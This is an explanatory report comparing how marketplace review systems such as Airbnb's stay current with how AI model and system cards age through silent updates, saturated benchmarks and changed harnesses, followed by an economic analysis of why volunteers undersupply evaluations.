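# Incentives for voluntary reviewers, and what they predict for keeping AI evaluation reports current

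## What is a closed-loop rating system, and what is an AI evaluation report?

Online marketplaces such as Airbnb, eBay and Amazon run reputation systems, which collect judgements about sellers, products or services and show them to later users. Customers supply most of those judgements for free. An AI evaluation report, meaning any published account of tests of an AI system, has a related purpose. People read it to learn what the system can do and how it is likely to behave. Companies that develop AI systems publish these reports, as do some outside organisations that test them. Ratings and evaluation reports can both go out of date, because the thing judged can change after the judgement appears. Marketplaces have worked on that problem for a long time, and how much of what they learned applies to AI depends on how similar ratings and evaluation reports are.

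### One rating's path through a marketplace

In the OECD's *Understanding Online Consumer Ratings and Reviews* (2019), a survey of the subject by the intergovernmental economic organisation, a rating is a mark on a scale, usually of stars, and a review is a customer's opinion or experience in words. The OECD keeps both apart from the reviews of experts, people whose training or experience gives them knowledge that ordinary buyers lack. (AI evaluation reports are mostly expert reviews in this sense, which will matter a good deal.)

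Airbnb, where people rent out rooms and homes for short stays, is a good example. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes how Airbnb's rating system worked between 2014 and 2016 in enough detail to follow a single rating from start to finish.

After a guest books a flat on Airbnb, stays there and checks out, Airbnb asks the guest and host to review each other, using email and notifications on its website and app. The guest gives an overall rating of one to five stars, separate ratings for things like cleanliness and location, and a written review. Both sides have 14 days. Airbnb publishes the reviews only once both are in or the 14 days are up, so neither side can retaliate for a bad review in their own. Guests reviewed about 65% of later stays at the listings in the study. Other platforms ask for reviews in much the same way. On Zocdoc, an American site for booking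 doctors' appointments, patients get an email three hours after the visit, a reminder a day later and another four days after that, according to Zocdoc's *Patient Reviews*, and they have up to 120 days to write a review.

What the next guest sees is less than what the last one wrote. Airbnb showed the text of each review at once, newest first, but it held back the stars until a listing had three ratings, and then showed only the average, rounded to the nearest half star. Suppose two guests have given five stars. If the third gives four, the average is 4.67 and the page shows 4.5; if the third gives three, the average is 4.33 and the page still shows 4.5. (Airbnb has since moved to two decimal places.)

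The rating then affects demand. Airbnb offered some guests a $25 coupon for reviewing a listing that had no reviews yet. It chose the listings at random, so Fradkin and Holtz could estimate the effect of one such review. Over the next 120 days, the review raised the listing's bookings by 9.1%, or about a third of a booking. Much of the increase seems to have come from the search page, which displayed the number of reviews. But the extra bookings were for shorter stays, and the hosts' revenue did not measurably rise.

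The last step is the seller's response, on which the Airbnb evidence is thin. Hosts whose guests got the coupon offer did not change the number of photos or the length of the description on their listing pages, which is weak evidence about whether they cleaned more thoroughly. In VQR's *He was OK*, a doctor describes trying to raise his star ratings. He set his watch to buzz five minutes into each appointment so that he wouldn't interrupt patients before then, rearranged the furniture in his exam rooms and got prescriptions refilled faster. His ratings went up. He was less sure that he had become a better doctor, since a change can please patients without being good for them. One doctor's account can't show how common this is, but it does show the whole feedback loop, in which ratings change demand, or the fear of losing it, which changes what the rated party does, which changes later ratings.

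### What "closed-loop" means

The term "closed-loop" has no settled meaning. Zocdoc calls its own system "closed-loop" because only patients who have seen the doctor can leave a review, whereas anyone, including the doctors themselves, can write one on an "open-loop" site. An engineer would more likely mean a system whose output is fed back to it as input.

Zocdoc's meaning is close to the one that staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, used in January 2022. The FTC's *Featuring Online Customer Reviews* calls a system "open" if all consumers can submit reviews and "closed" if only verified buyers or users can. Fake reviews get into both, but the operator of an open system may find it harder to tell which reviews are genuine. Every Airbnb review belongs to a particular transaction, so someone would at least have to book a stay to post a fake one. The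 OECD also mentions hybrids, which are open systems that display reviews from confirmed and unconfirmed buyers together.

In this report, a closed-loop rating system is one in which only verified users can rate and the ratings affect the party being rated. A system can have one of these features without the other. Reviews on a site where anyone can post can still change how many customers a restaurant gets, while a hotel that surveys its actual guests but keeps the answers private has verification without public pressure.

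In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use whether or not they helped to pay for it, and that is not used up when people use it. A published review is a public good because any number of travellers can read it. Free riding means using a public good without contributing to it. A traveller who reads forty reviews, books a flat and never writes a review is free riding, and so is a firm that picks its AI model by reading other people's tests. Fradkin and Holtz start from the worry that free riding will lead volunteers to write too few reviews.

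### Model cards, system cards and outside reports

The modern AI evaluation report goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal by a group based mostly at Google. The group noticed that electronic components came with datasheets but machine-learning models had nothing comparable. They asked developers to release each model with a record of one or two pages. It would name the developer, date and version, state what the model was and was not for, and give test results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

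Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide range of readers, including other developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and the people whom a model's decisions might affect. They thought developers would have their own reason to publish, since a card helps potential users see which model suits them. They also anticipated the problem of ageing, since readers could use the version field to check whether they had the latest version and to match known bugs to the right one.

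Current reports cover far more. Google DeepMind still calls its documents model cards, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards", which cover the safeguards and products around a model as well as the model itself. The developer writes these reports, which makes them first-party evaluations, and usually publishes them with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, describes tests that the company ran before deployment. Anthropic (2026) also summarizes its reports for general readers on a page called the Transparency Hub. Reports sometimes come out after the model. On 2 April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already in use, was "forthcoming", and a week later Fortune (2025) reported that it had not appeared.

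Regulators also read evaluation reports, and they can get a fuller version than the public, which may see only a summary. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), developers who sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market. It contains evaluation results, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, and samples of the model's outputs.

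People outside the developer also evaluate AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation, done in-house, through second-party evaluation, done under contract, to third-party evaluation, done by people independent of the developer. Some evaluations are hard to place on it. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" variant and the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers). METR called the evaluation independent, but disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR counts as a third party here because it is a separate organisation, but Airbnb guests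 don't need the host's approval to post a review.

Outside testers with early access usually work in the last weeks before a release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates that testers and developers have given. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 and two to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had from 2 to 9 April 2026 to test GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved before the model was final, so they may have differed from the version customers got.

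Once a model is released, anyone with an account can try it, and many people publish what they find. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources published after the models they evaluate were released, and third parties alone produced 211 of them. So there are many outside evaluators, but few have the access, time and skill for the harder tests.

Readers often cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and third parties on how much they disclosed, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how they had tested it, but only 0.35 on the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on who chose and paid them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report with low scores could still describe excellent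 tests.

### When a report is current

Staufer and colleagues also want each report to state its "obsolescence criteria", the events after which readers should stop relying on it. Such criteria require a definition of "current". Here, a report is current if it describes the system now served, its tests still measure what their designers meant them to measure, and the conditions of use have not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out on 3 September 2026 and had six entries in its change log by the end of that month, illustrates all three conditions.

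Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish names that refer to a product line from names that refer to a single fixed version, called a snapshot. A snapshot's identifier never points to any other version. An alias is a model name that stays the same while the version behind it changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has moved it through several models. A developer can also alter a system's behaviour without changing the model, by changing a safety filter or the standing instructions that the model receives. Such a change is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and is not disclosed. A report on a snapshot can therefore stay true of that snapshot indefinitely but be useless to someone who calls the alias. OpenAI's card gives a similar warning that scores published at a model's launch describe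 the version tested then, and that later cards may give different figures for the same model because those figures come from a later version.

Tests become outdated too. A test is saturated when nearly every new model gets close to full marks, so it can no longer show which of them is safer. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page) because they were saturated. Other scores need correcting because they were wrong from the start, regardless of their age. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run.

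The way a model is used can change while the model and its tests stay the same. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of how a model answers questions in a chat don't show how it will behave when it works all day unattended.

The EU code has nearly the same list. It requires signatories to update a Model Report when the model's capabilities, use or integration into other systems have materially changed, or when developments have undermined the validity of the tests. It also lists serious incidents, which are perhaps better seen as evidence that one of these changes has already happened. The examples of obsolescence criteria in *Audit Cards* (fine-tuning, changed components, a changed deployment context) cover the system and its use but leave out the ageing of the test, which is probably the easiest of the three to overlook.

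Refreshing an evaluation means repeating or revising it so that its report describes the system now in use. Developers keep the timing flexible. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that cards may be updated "from time-to-time".

### Where the comparison strains

An outsider who wants to update a report needs the developer's cooperation, or at least its tolerance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of service of nine providers and found that six either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage it. Access to one version also doesn't carry over to the next. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies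 frequently update their systems without letting third parties assess them again. Outsiders would also have many reports to keep current. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 16 cards for the Gemini family alone dated between January and early November 2026.

The most important difference may be that an Airbnb guest has already paid for the stay and slept there, so the review takes only the time to write it. An evaluator usually runs the model in order to evaluate it, and so has to pay for the run as well as write the report.

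| | Marketplace review | AI evaluation report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review | Minutes of a customer's time | Often days or weeks of specialists' work, plus computing |
| Number of reviewers | Potentially every customer | Before release, the developer and a few outside teams; after it, many more outsiders with ordinary access |
| How often the thing reviewed changes | Slowly for a flat or a doctor's practice, faster for software | Every few weeks or months, sometimes without notice |
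| Who controls access | Anyone who buys can review | The developer, through invitations, contracts and terms of service |
| Has the reviewer used the product anyway? | Yes | Usually not; the use is part of the test |

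## How quickly do AI evaluation reports stop describing the system in use?

Evaluation reports go out of date at very different speeds, depending on whether it is the system, the test or the use that changes.

### When the system changes

DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" gives a rough idea of the speed. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name through DeepSeek's release notes and found ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months, or about one every two months. Suppose a company read a safety evaluation of the model behind "deepseek-chat" in May 2024 and wrote software that called that name. Nineteen months later the software could still call the same name, but the evaluation would describe a model that DeepSeek had replaced many times. DeepSeek announced these releases, so the company could have kept track by reading the notes, but it would still have needed a new evaluation.

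Readers may also be unable to tell which version of a system a report describes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. Customers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) can request a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI did not specify in the card which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who reran the tests and got different results couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the system or the auditor had picked the wrong snapshot.

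Abraham and Bucknall wrote a scorecard of 29 questions to find out how common such gaps are. The questions cover topics including version names, release notes, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and the models customers get. They scored nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also looked at seven hosts, which are services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI that run models for customers, often models that other companies developed.

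One person scored all the developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the developers. When every developer had scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. Meta came last with 8, but part of its service was behind a waiting list at the time, so the scorer may have missed some of its practices.

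| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents an identifier that fixes one exact version | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
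| Lets an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these developers clearly do test their models and publish the results. What readers lack is a way to connect the results to the model they are using. The one developer that names its evaluated snapshot is Anthropic, and it earned only partial credit. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so those figures don't all describe the model that customers get. (For a safety report, the highest score may well be the more useful one.)

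Even with a perfectly labelled report, outsiders would have to take the developer's word that it describes the system in use. The API returns a model name with each call, but the developer supplies that name. Outsiders have no public way to check that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), standing instructions and safety filters are the ones in the report. Chatbot users have less information. Seven of the developers run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

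The same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's listing for the model ran until 10 September, 143 days later. Anthropic presumably had little reason to update a report on a model it no longer served.

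A better link is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a string computed from the files, so any change to the files changes the string. An evaluator who records the hash can check later whether the same version is still running. No other company in the sample offered an equivalent.

Without such a label, outsiders can look for changes by sending a model the same questions at intervals and comparing the answers. Abraham and Bucknall cite studies from 2021 to 2024 that used this method to catch commercial AI services changing, often without notice. Those studies are too old to show how quickly current systems change, but researchers have since published cheaper ways to detect changes.

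The developers' contracts may discourage people from using those methods. Of the six developers whose terms of service restrict benchmarking, only Cohere bans it outright, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a company could plausibly interpret to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. That dispute was between direct competitors, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat an academic or a hobbyist. Abraham and Bucknall didn't try to count the evaluators these clauses discourage.

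Their scorecard also can't show how often the nine developers changed their systems, because it measures disclosure at a single point in time. The deepseek-chat figure is the closest thing in the paper to a rate of change, and it comes from a company that documented its changes.

### When the test wears out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning. A model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by playing. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people new to the game need. A model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

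When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's next flagship model.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according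 to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as saturating ARC-AGI-3. This is true with the adapted harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is almost no evidence that it is better than its predecessor, which scored 99.9%. With the standard harness, the later model gained nearly eight points and was still thirty points short of 100%. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no longer useful for comparing models that can keep their reasoning, though it still separates models that can't.

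A report written in April 2026 could have cited the 0.51% score as evidence that AI systems were very bad at learning unfamiliar rules by trial and error. The score is still correct for the model tested, but it stopped describing what AI systems can do in less than six months. A buyer who picked Sol in August for its best verified score would have made a good choice, but would have needed to reconsider it in September.

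A score on a safety test could go out of date as quickly as a score on ARC-AGI-3, which isn't a safety test. A low score on a test of some dangerous ability is reassuring, but readers who take it as a statement about AI systems in general will be reassured for too long.

Test makers respond by writing harder tests. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and its predecessor is nearly solved too: the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. But a new test doesn't update old reports, because nobody can convert a score on ARC-AGI-2 into a score on ARC-AGI-3. To compare an older model with newer ones, someone has to run the older model on the new test.

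Tests can also become less informative when their questions, or close copies, end up in models' training data, because a model may then do well by remembering answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. When a score on a public test rises, readers therefore often have no good way to tell how much of the rise comes from improved ability.

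### When the use changes

The third way a report ages is through changes to the harness, as the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses suggests. On 29 July 2026, before Astra came out, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. OpenAI turned on two settings in its API, one that keeps the reasoning and one that condenses the history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

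Zeng and colleagues got a much higher score from the same model without changing its weights. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The procedure was somewhat generous, because they reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, but that can hardly account for most of the rise from 13%.

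The same model therefore scored about 13%, 38% and 95% on the public set, depending on how it was used. A report that gave only the first score would have been out of date as soon as customers copied either of the other two methods, even though OpenAI hadn't changed the model. Games are an unusually simple case, though, because unlike most work they have clear scores.

 

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses legal research to show how much can change between testing a model and using it. A developer tests a model on legal questions and supplies the relevant text. Another company builds the model into a product that searches for the text itself. A law firm has its lawyers check the product's memos, and the checked memos then affect clients. The thing being examined differs at each stage, even though every stage can be called "legal".

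Reynolds's main claim is that even when the evidence for each of two steps is good enough for the purpose at hand, the evidence for taking one after the other may not be. To join the steps, an evaluator has to show that they match in what was tested, the cases used, the conditions, the outcome and the period covered, or supply separate evidence that links them.

Some companies have skipped that work. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because the tools looked up real documents before answering. When researchers later tested such tools, they found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

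Reynolds's argument covers any move from a test to a use, whether or not time has passed. It applies to ageing reports because customers can change the cases, the conditions and the outcome that matters without telling the developer. OpenAI added its appendix on always-on agents only 26 days after it published the Astra system card, but those agents were its own product. Other companies can build equally unusual products on Astra, and OpenAI may never hear about them.

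Marketplace reviews largely avoid this problem because the reviewers are the users. If an Airbnb host's guests change from tourists to people working remotely, the new guests will complain about the wifi. Evaluation reports don't change in the same way when an AI system's users change.

### Whether readers can notice

An out-of-date score does less harm if someone else has tested the same model recently, or if readers can see how the evaluator ran the original test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked how often either is true. They combined public results from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions into a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The database over-represents English-language tests and the largest models.

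Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Results from the developer alone were much less common on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on agent benchmarks (15.1%). Outsiders do run safety tests, but they seldom seem to repeat a test that someone else has already run on the same model.

Most results also lacked the details a second evaluator would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues looked for only a few settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing for 96.5% of results. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and never found either. This is a serious gap, since two settings nearly tripled Sol's score. When a new score differs from an old one, a reader usually can't tell whether the model changed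 or the evaluator ran the test differently.

Developers were worse than outsiders at recording these settings. On the 180 pairings that both had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in none.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among all the pairings with more than one reporter, only 7.2% had a difference that large, so the share depends heavily on which results are counted. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance, which can easily produce differences of that size on a small test. The disagreements are common enough to cast doubt on a single unrepeated score, but they don't show that half of all published scores are wrong.

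The database has a field for recording whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, has been retired or has been replaced, but the field was empty in every entry. Readers therefore can't yet use the database to find out which scores are obsolete. The project is new and contributors fill in the field voluntarily, so its emptiness is weak evidence about their diligence.

### How often developers revise their reports

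The Foundation Model Transparency Index has graded the AI industry three times since 2023. In the 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the questions and added companies, so the fall probably overstates how much openness declined.

The two most relevant of the Index's 100 indicators are whether the developer discloses a protocol for versioning and retiring the model and whether it discloses a change log. Neither covers how often the developer updates its evaluation results. The evaluation indicators cover whether the developer tested the model before release and published the results at release, so a company could earn those points and never update the report.

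Other work on documentation has the same gap. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, write that major changes to models "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to their documentation. They may well be right, but they scored how complete the documents were and did not track them over time. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose an update after every major version change or significant round of further training. That rule would not cover changes to a safety filter or to the standing instructions.

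None of these works counts how often developers revise a card after release, and neither do Abraham and Bucknall or Reuel and colleagues, so a direct measurement may not exist.

The evidence is scattered. OpenAI made six change-log entries for Astra within a month, so a developer can revise a card often when it wants to. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers document substantial new evaluations when they release a major new model. This suggests that developers mostly write a new card for each new model and leave the old card roughly as it was. If so, reports will be fairly current for people who switch to each new model as it comes out, but not for people who stay on an older one.

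Outsiders could measure this without the developers' help. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many model cards, and Abraham and Bucknall used copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date to reconstruct documents that had changed. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, so repeating this every month would cost very little. Finding changes that developers never documented is harder. Abraham and Bucknall suggest comparing the number of changes to a deployed system with the number its developer documented, which would require someone to monitor the APIs continuously.

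## Why does anyone review for free, and how large is the shortfall?

Rerunning an evaluation takes effort and mostly benefits people other than the evaluator. The same is true of writing a hotel review, yet guests write huge numbers of reviews. In both cases, the same few quantities determine whether someone does the work and whether society would gain from it.

### When a review is worth writing

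Let *c* be the time, effort and money it takes to write a review, and let *b* be what the writer gets out of it, such as satisfaction or a better reputation. Someone who considers only their own interests will write the review if *b* is greater than *c*. Now let *V* be the review's value to everyone who reads it. Society gains if *b* + *V* is greater than *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *V*, a self-interested person won't write the review, even though society would gain from it.

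Suppose a hotel guest would need ten minutes to write a review and values that time at $2. Being helpful is worth only $1.50 to her, so she doesn't write it. If 100 later travellers would each have gained 20 cents from her advice, society loses a net $19.50.

In the other example, testing an AI model would cost a team of experts $200,000. The team would gain $20,000 in reputation and useful knowledge, leaving it $180,000 short. If 500 companies would each have gained $2,000 from reading the results, society loses a net $820,000 when the team doesn't run the test.

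The hotel's gap is far easier to close. Guests differ in how much they like giving advice and how quickly they type, so many will already find a review worth writing. A shorter form or a well-timed reminder may persuade others, and platforms have run experiments to test this. But people's generosity rarely varies enough to cover a gap of $180,000, and a reminder can't cover it either.

Some missing reviews are no loss, because *V* shrinks as the number of reviews grows. The five-hundredth review of a hotel adds almost nothing to the first 499.

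### A market for evaluations

One remedy is for readers to pay for reviews. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) works out how such payments would have to operate. In its model, trying the product is a burden but telling others about it is not. That assumption fits AI evaluation better than hotel reviews, because most evaluators run an AI model only to test it.

They identified three problems: too few evaluations, the wrong people going first, and an ideal number of evaluations that depends on what the early ones find. Small games with two potential buyers, here called Ann and Bob, show how the first two problems arise. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and if either buyer tries it, both learn which it is.

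Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and two people would each gain 10 from a good one and lose 12 from a bad one. Trying it without knowing its quality is worth −1 on average. Waiting while the other person tries it is worth 5 on average, because the one who waits buys only if the product is good. Together they would be 4 better off if one of them went first. But each prefers to wait whatever the other does, so neither tries it and both get nothing.

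If Bob's stakes rise, so that he gains 40 or loses 20, trying the product blind is worth 10 to him on average. He therefore goes first and Ann waits, for a total of 15. If Ann went first, she would lose 1 on average, but Bob could then avoid a bad product, which would raise his average to 20 and the total to 19. Ann has no reason to go first unless she is paid, and Avery and colleagues compare her to a king's taster.

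Even people who would try the product if they were alone may wait for someone else to try it first. Suppose two people are each equally likely to gain 12 or lose 10. Trying the product is worth 1 on average, but letting the other person try it first and learning the result is worth 6. If each round of delay reduces the value by 5%, then in equilibrium each person tries the product immediately only about 1% of the time. On average, neither ends up better off than they would have been alone, because the delay cancels out what they could have gained from sharing information.

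The third problem arises only with more than two people. In another example, Ann and Bob have little at stake, and Carol stands to gain or lose 1,000. The product is probably good, but any one person's impression is wrong a quarter of the time. Carol would be willing to go first, but it is better if Ann does. If Ann likes the product, Carol should buy it at once. If Ann dislikes it, Bob should try it next, and Carol should buy only if he likes it. The right number of evaluations depends on Ann's impression, so nobody can fix it in advance.

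Avery and colleagues solve these problems with a broker, possibly a computer program, that pays people to go first. When Ann has less at stake than Bob, the broker offers 7 to whoever tries the product first and tells each of them that the other will accept if they decline. Ann gets 6 by accepting (−1 + 7) and 5 by waiting, so she accepts. Bob would get 17 by accepting and 20 by waiting, so he waits, and the same offer to both puts them in the right order. With more people, the broker can offer payments that depend on earlier results, for example by paying Bob to try the product if Ann dislikes it.

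Someone has to fund the payments. Avery and colleagues prove that an efficient scheme can always have any two of three desirable properties, but not always all three: the broker charges everyone the same price for the same thing, it balances its budget, and everyone is free to stay out. To cover its costs, the broker may have to charge each reader nearly all that the evaluation is worth to them, so different readers would pay different prices. An outside funder avoids this problem because the broker no longer has to balance its budget.

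The scheme also assumes that the broker knows the range of people's gains and losses, and that evaluators report honestly and put in a fixed amount of effort. Evaluators of AI systems can vary their effort a lot, so a flat payment could buy a poor test.

Avery and colleagues also noticed that mistakes about good products last longer than mistakes about bad ones. After a few bad reviews, people stop trying a good product, so nobody finds out that the reviews were wrong. A bad product with good early reviews keeps attracting buyers, who soon find out that it is bad. An outdated bad report on an AI model might persist in the same way after the developer has fixed the fault, at least if the report puts people off using the model.

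### What people did in the laboratory

Deck and Wilson (2005), in *Auction Markets for Evaluations*, tested a version of this market on 100 students at George Mason University. The students played in groups of four for 48 rounds. In each round, an imaginary product was equally likely to be good or bad, and anyone in the group could volunteer to try it within 30 seconds. A player who cared only about money would never volunteer, because trying the product lost 10 experimental dollars on average. Each player got 24 if nobody tried it, and if someone did, the others could expect between 62 and 172, depending on their assigned payoffs.

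Many participants volunteered. Twelve of the 100 tried the product in at least half of rounds 13 to 24, before Deck and Wilson introduced any payments. Still, in many rounds nobody tried it, and the volunteers were often not the people for whom waiting was worth least.

Experimental dollars converted at 200 to one US dollar, so volunteering cost only 17 cents on average compared with a round in which nobody acted. The experiment is good evidence that free riding is less common than simple theory predicts when an evaluation costs cents, but it can't show how people behave when the cost is thousands of dollars.

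Most groups then switched to one of four kinds of auction. In each, the group chose one person to try the product, and the other three split that person's payment. All four improved the results, partly because an auction always produced an evaluator, whereas sometimes nobody volunteered. When Deck and Wilson compared the auctions with a hypothetical rule that picked someone at random whenever nobody volunteered, the auctions' advantage was only 5.3 percentage points on their measure of efficiency. Ensuring that someone did the job therefore seems to have mattered more than finding the best person for it.

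Theory predicted a price of 54 experimental dollars, but the median price in a session ranged from about 3 to 109. Some people will evaluate for almost nothing and others want a lot, so a single fixed fee would overpay some and fail to attract others.

Volunteering declined from the first half of the experiment to the second in the five groups that never got an auction. That is a small sample, but the result is directly relevant to evaluations that someone has to repeat.

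### Many ratings or one good test

The harm from free riding also depends on how contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three cases. In the standard case, contributions add up. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when a flood gets in at the lowest point of a sea wall. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

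One guest's star rating may reflect a bad mood or a noisy neighbour, but the average of fifty is fairly reliable, and each new rating improves it slightly. A demanding test of an AI model is closer to a best-shot good, whose value depends on the best single contribution. If a hundred people each ask a model a few questions about dangerous viruses, their answers don't substitute for one careful test by biosecurity specialists.

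Hirshleifer showed that the undersupply is worst for best-shot goods, where only the best contribution counts, milder for goods where contributions add up, and mildest for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the level. Hotel ratings add up, so mine still helps after you post yours. But a worse evaluation from me is useless if you run a thorough one, so I have a stronger reason to wait and see whether you will. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this ranking in the laboratory by having people contribute one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

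AI evaluation is only partly a best-shot good, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes and different teams can look for different dangers. But Reuel and colleagues found that evaluators seldom repeat each other's tests. This may be because evaluators regard a test as done once somebody has done it, or simply because there are so many models and benchmarks.

Some of a hotel's guests add new ratings each month, which gradually updates its average. When an AI model changes, however, a specialist evaluation of it stays out of date until someone decides to redo most of the work.

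### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a game that isolates the problem of waiting for someone else to act. Each of *N* people can volunteer at a cost *c*. If at least one person volunteers, everyone receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. The players choose at the same time and can't talk to each other.

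Here *b* is what each player gains from having the job done, regardless of who does it. Any player would therefore do the job if they were alone. With others around, each hopes that someone else will do it. Everyone waiting can't be an equilibrium, because any one player would then gain by acting. In the equilibrium where all the players behave alike, each volunteers with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between volunteering and waiting.

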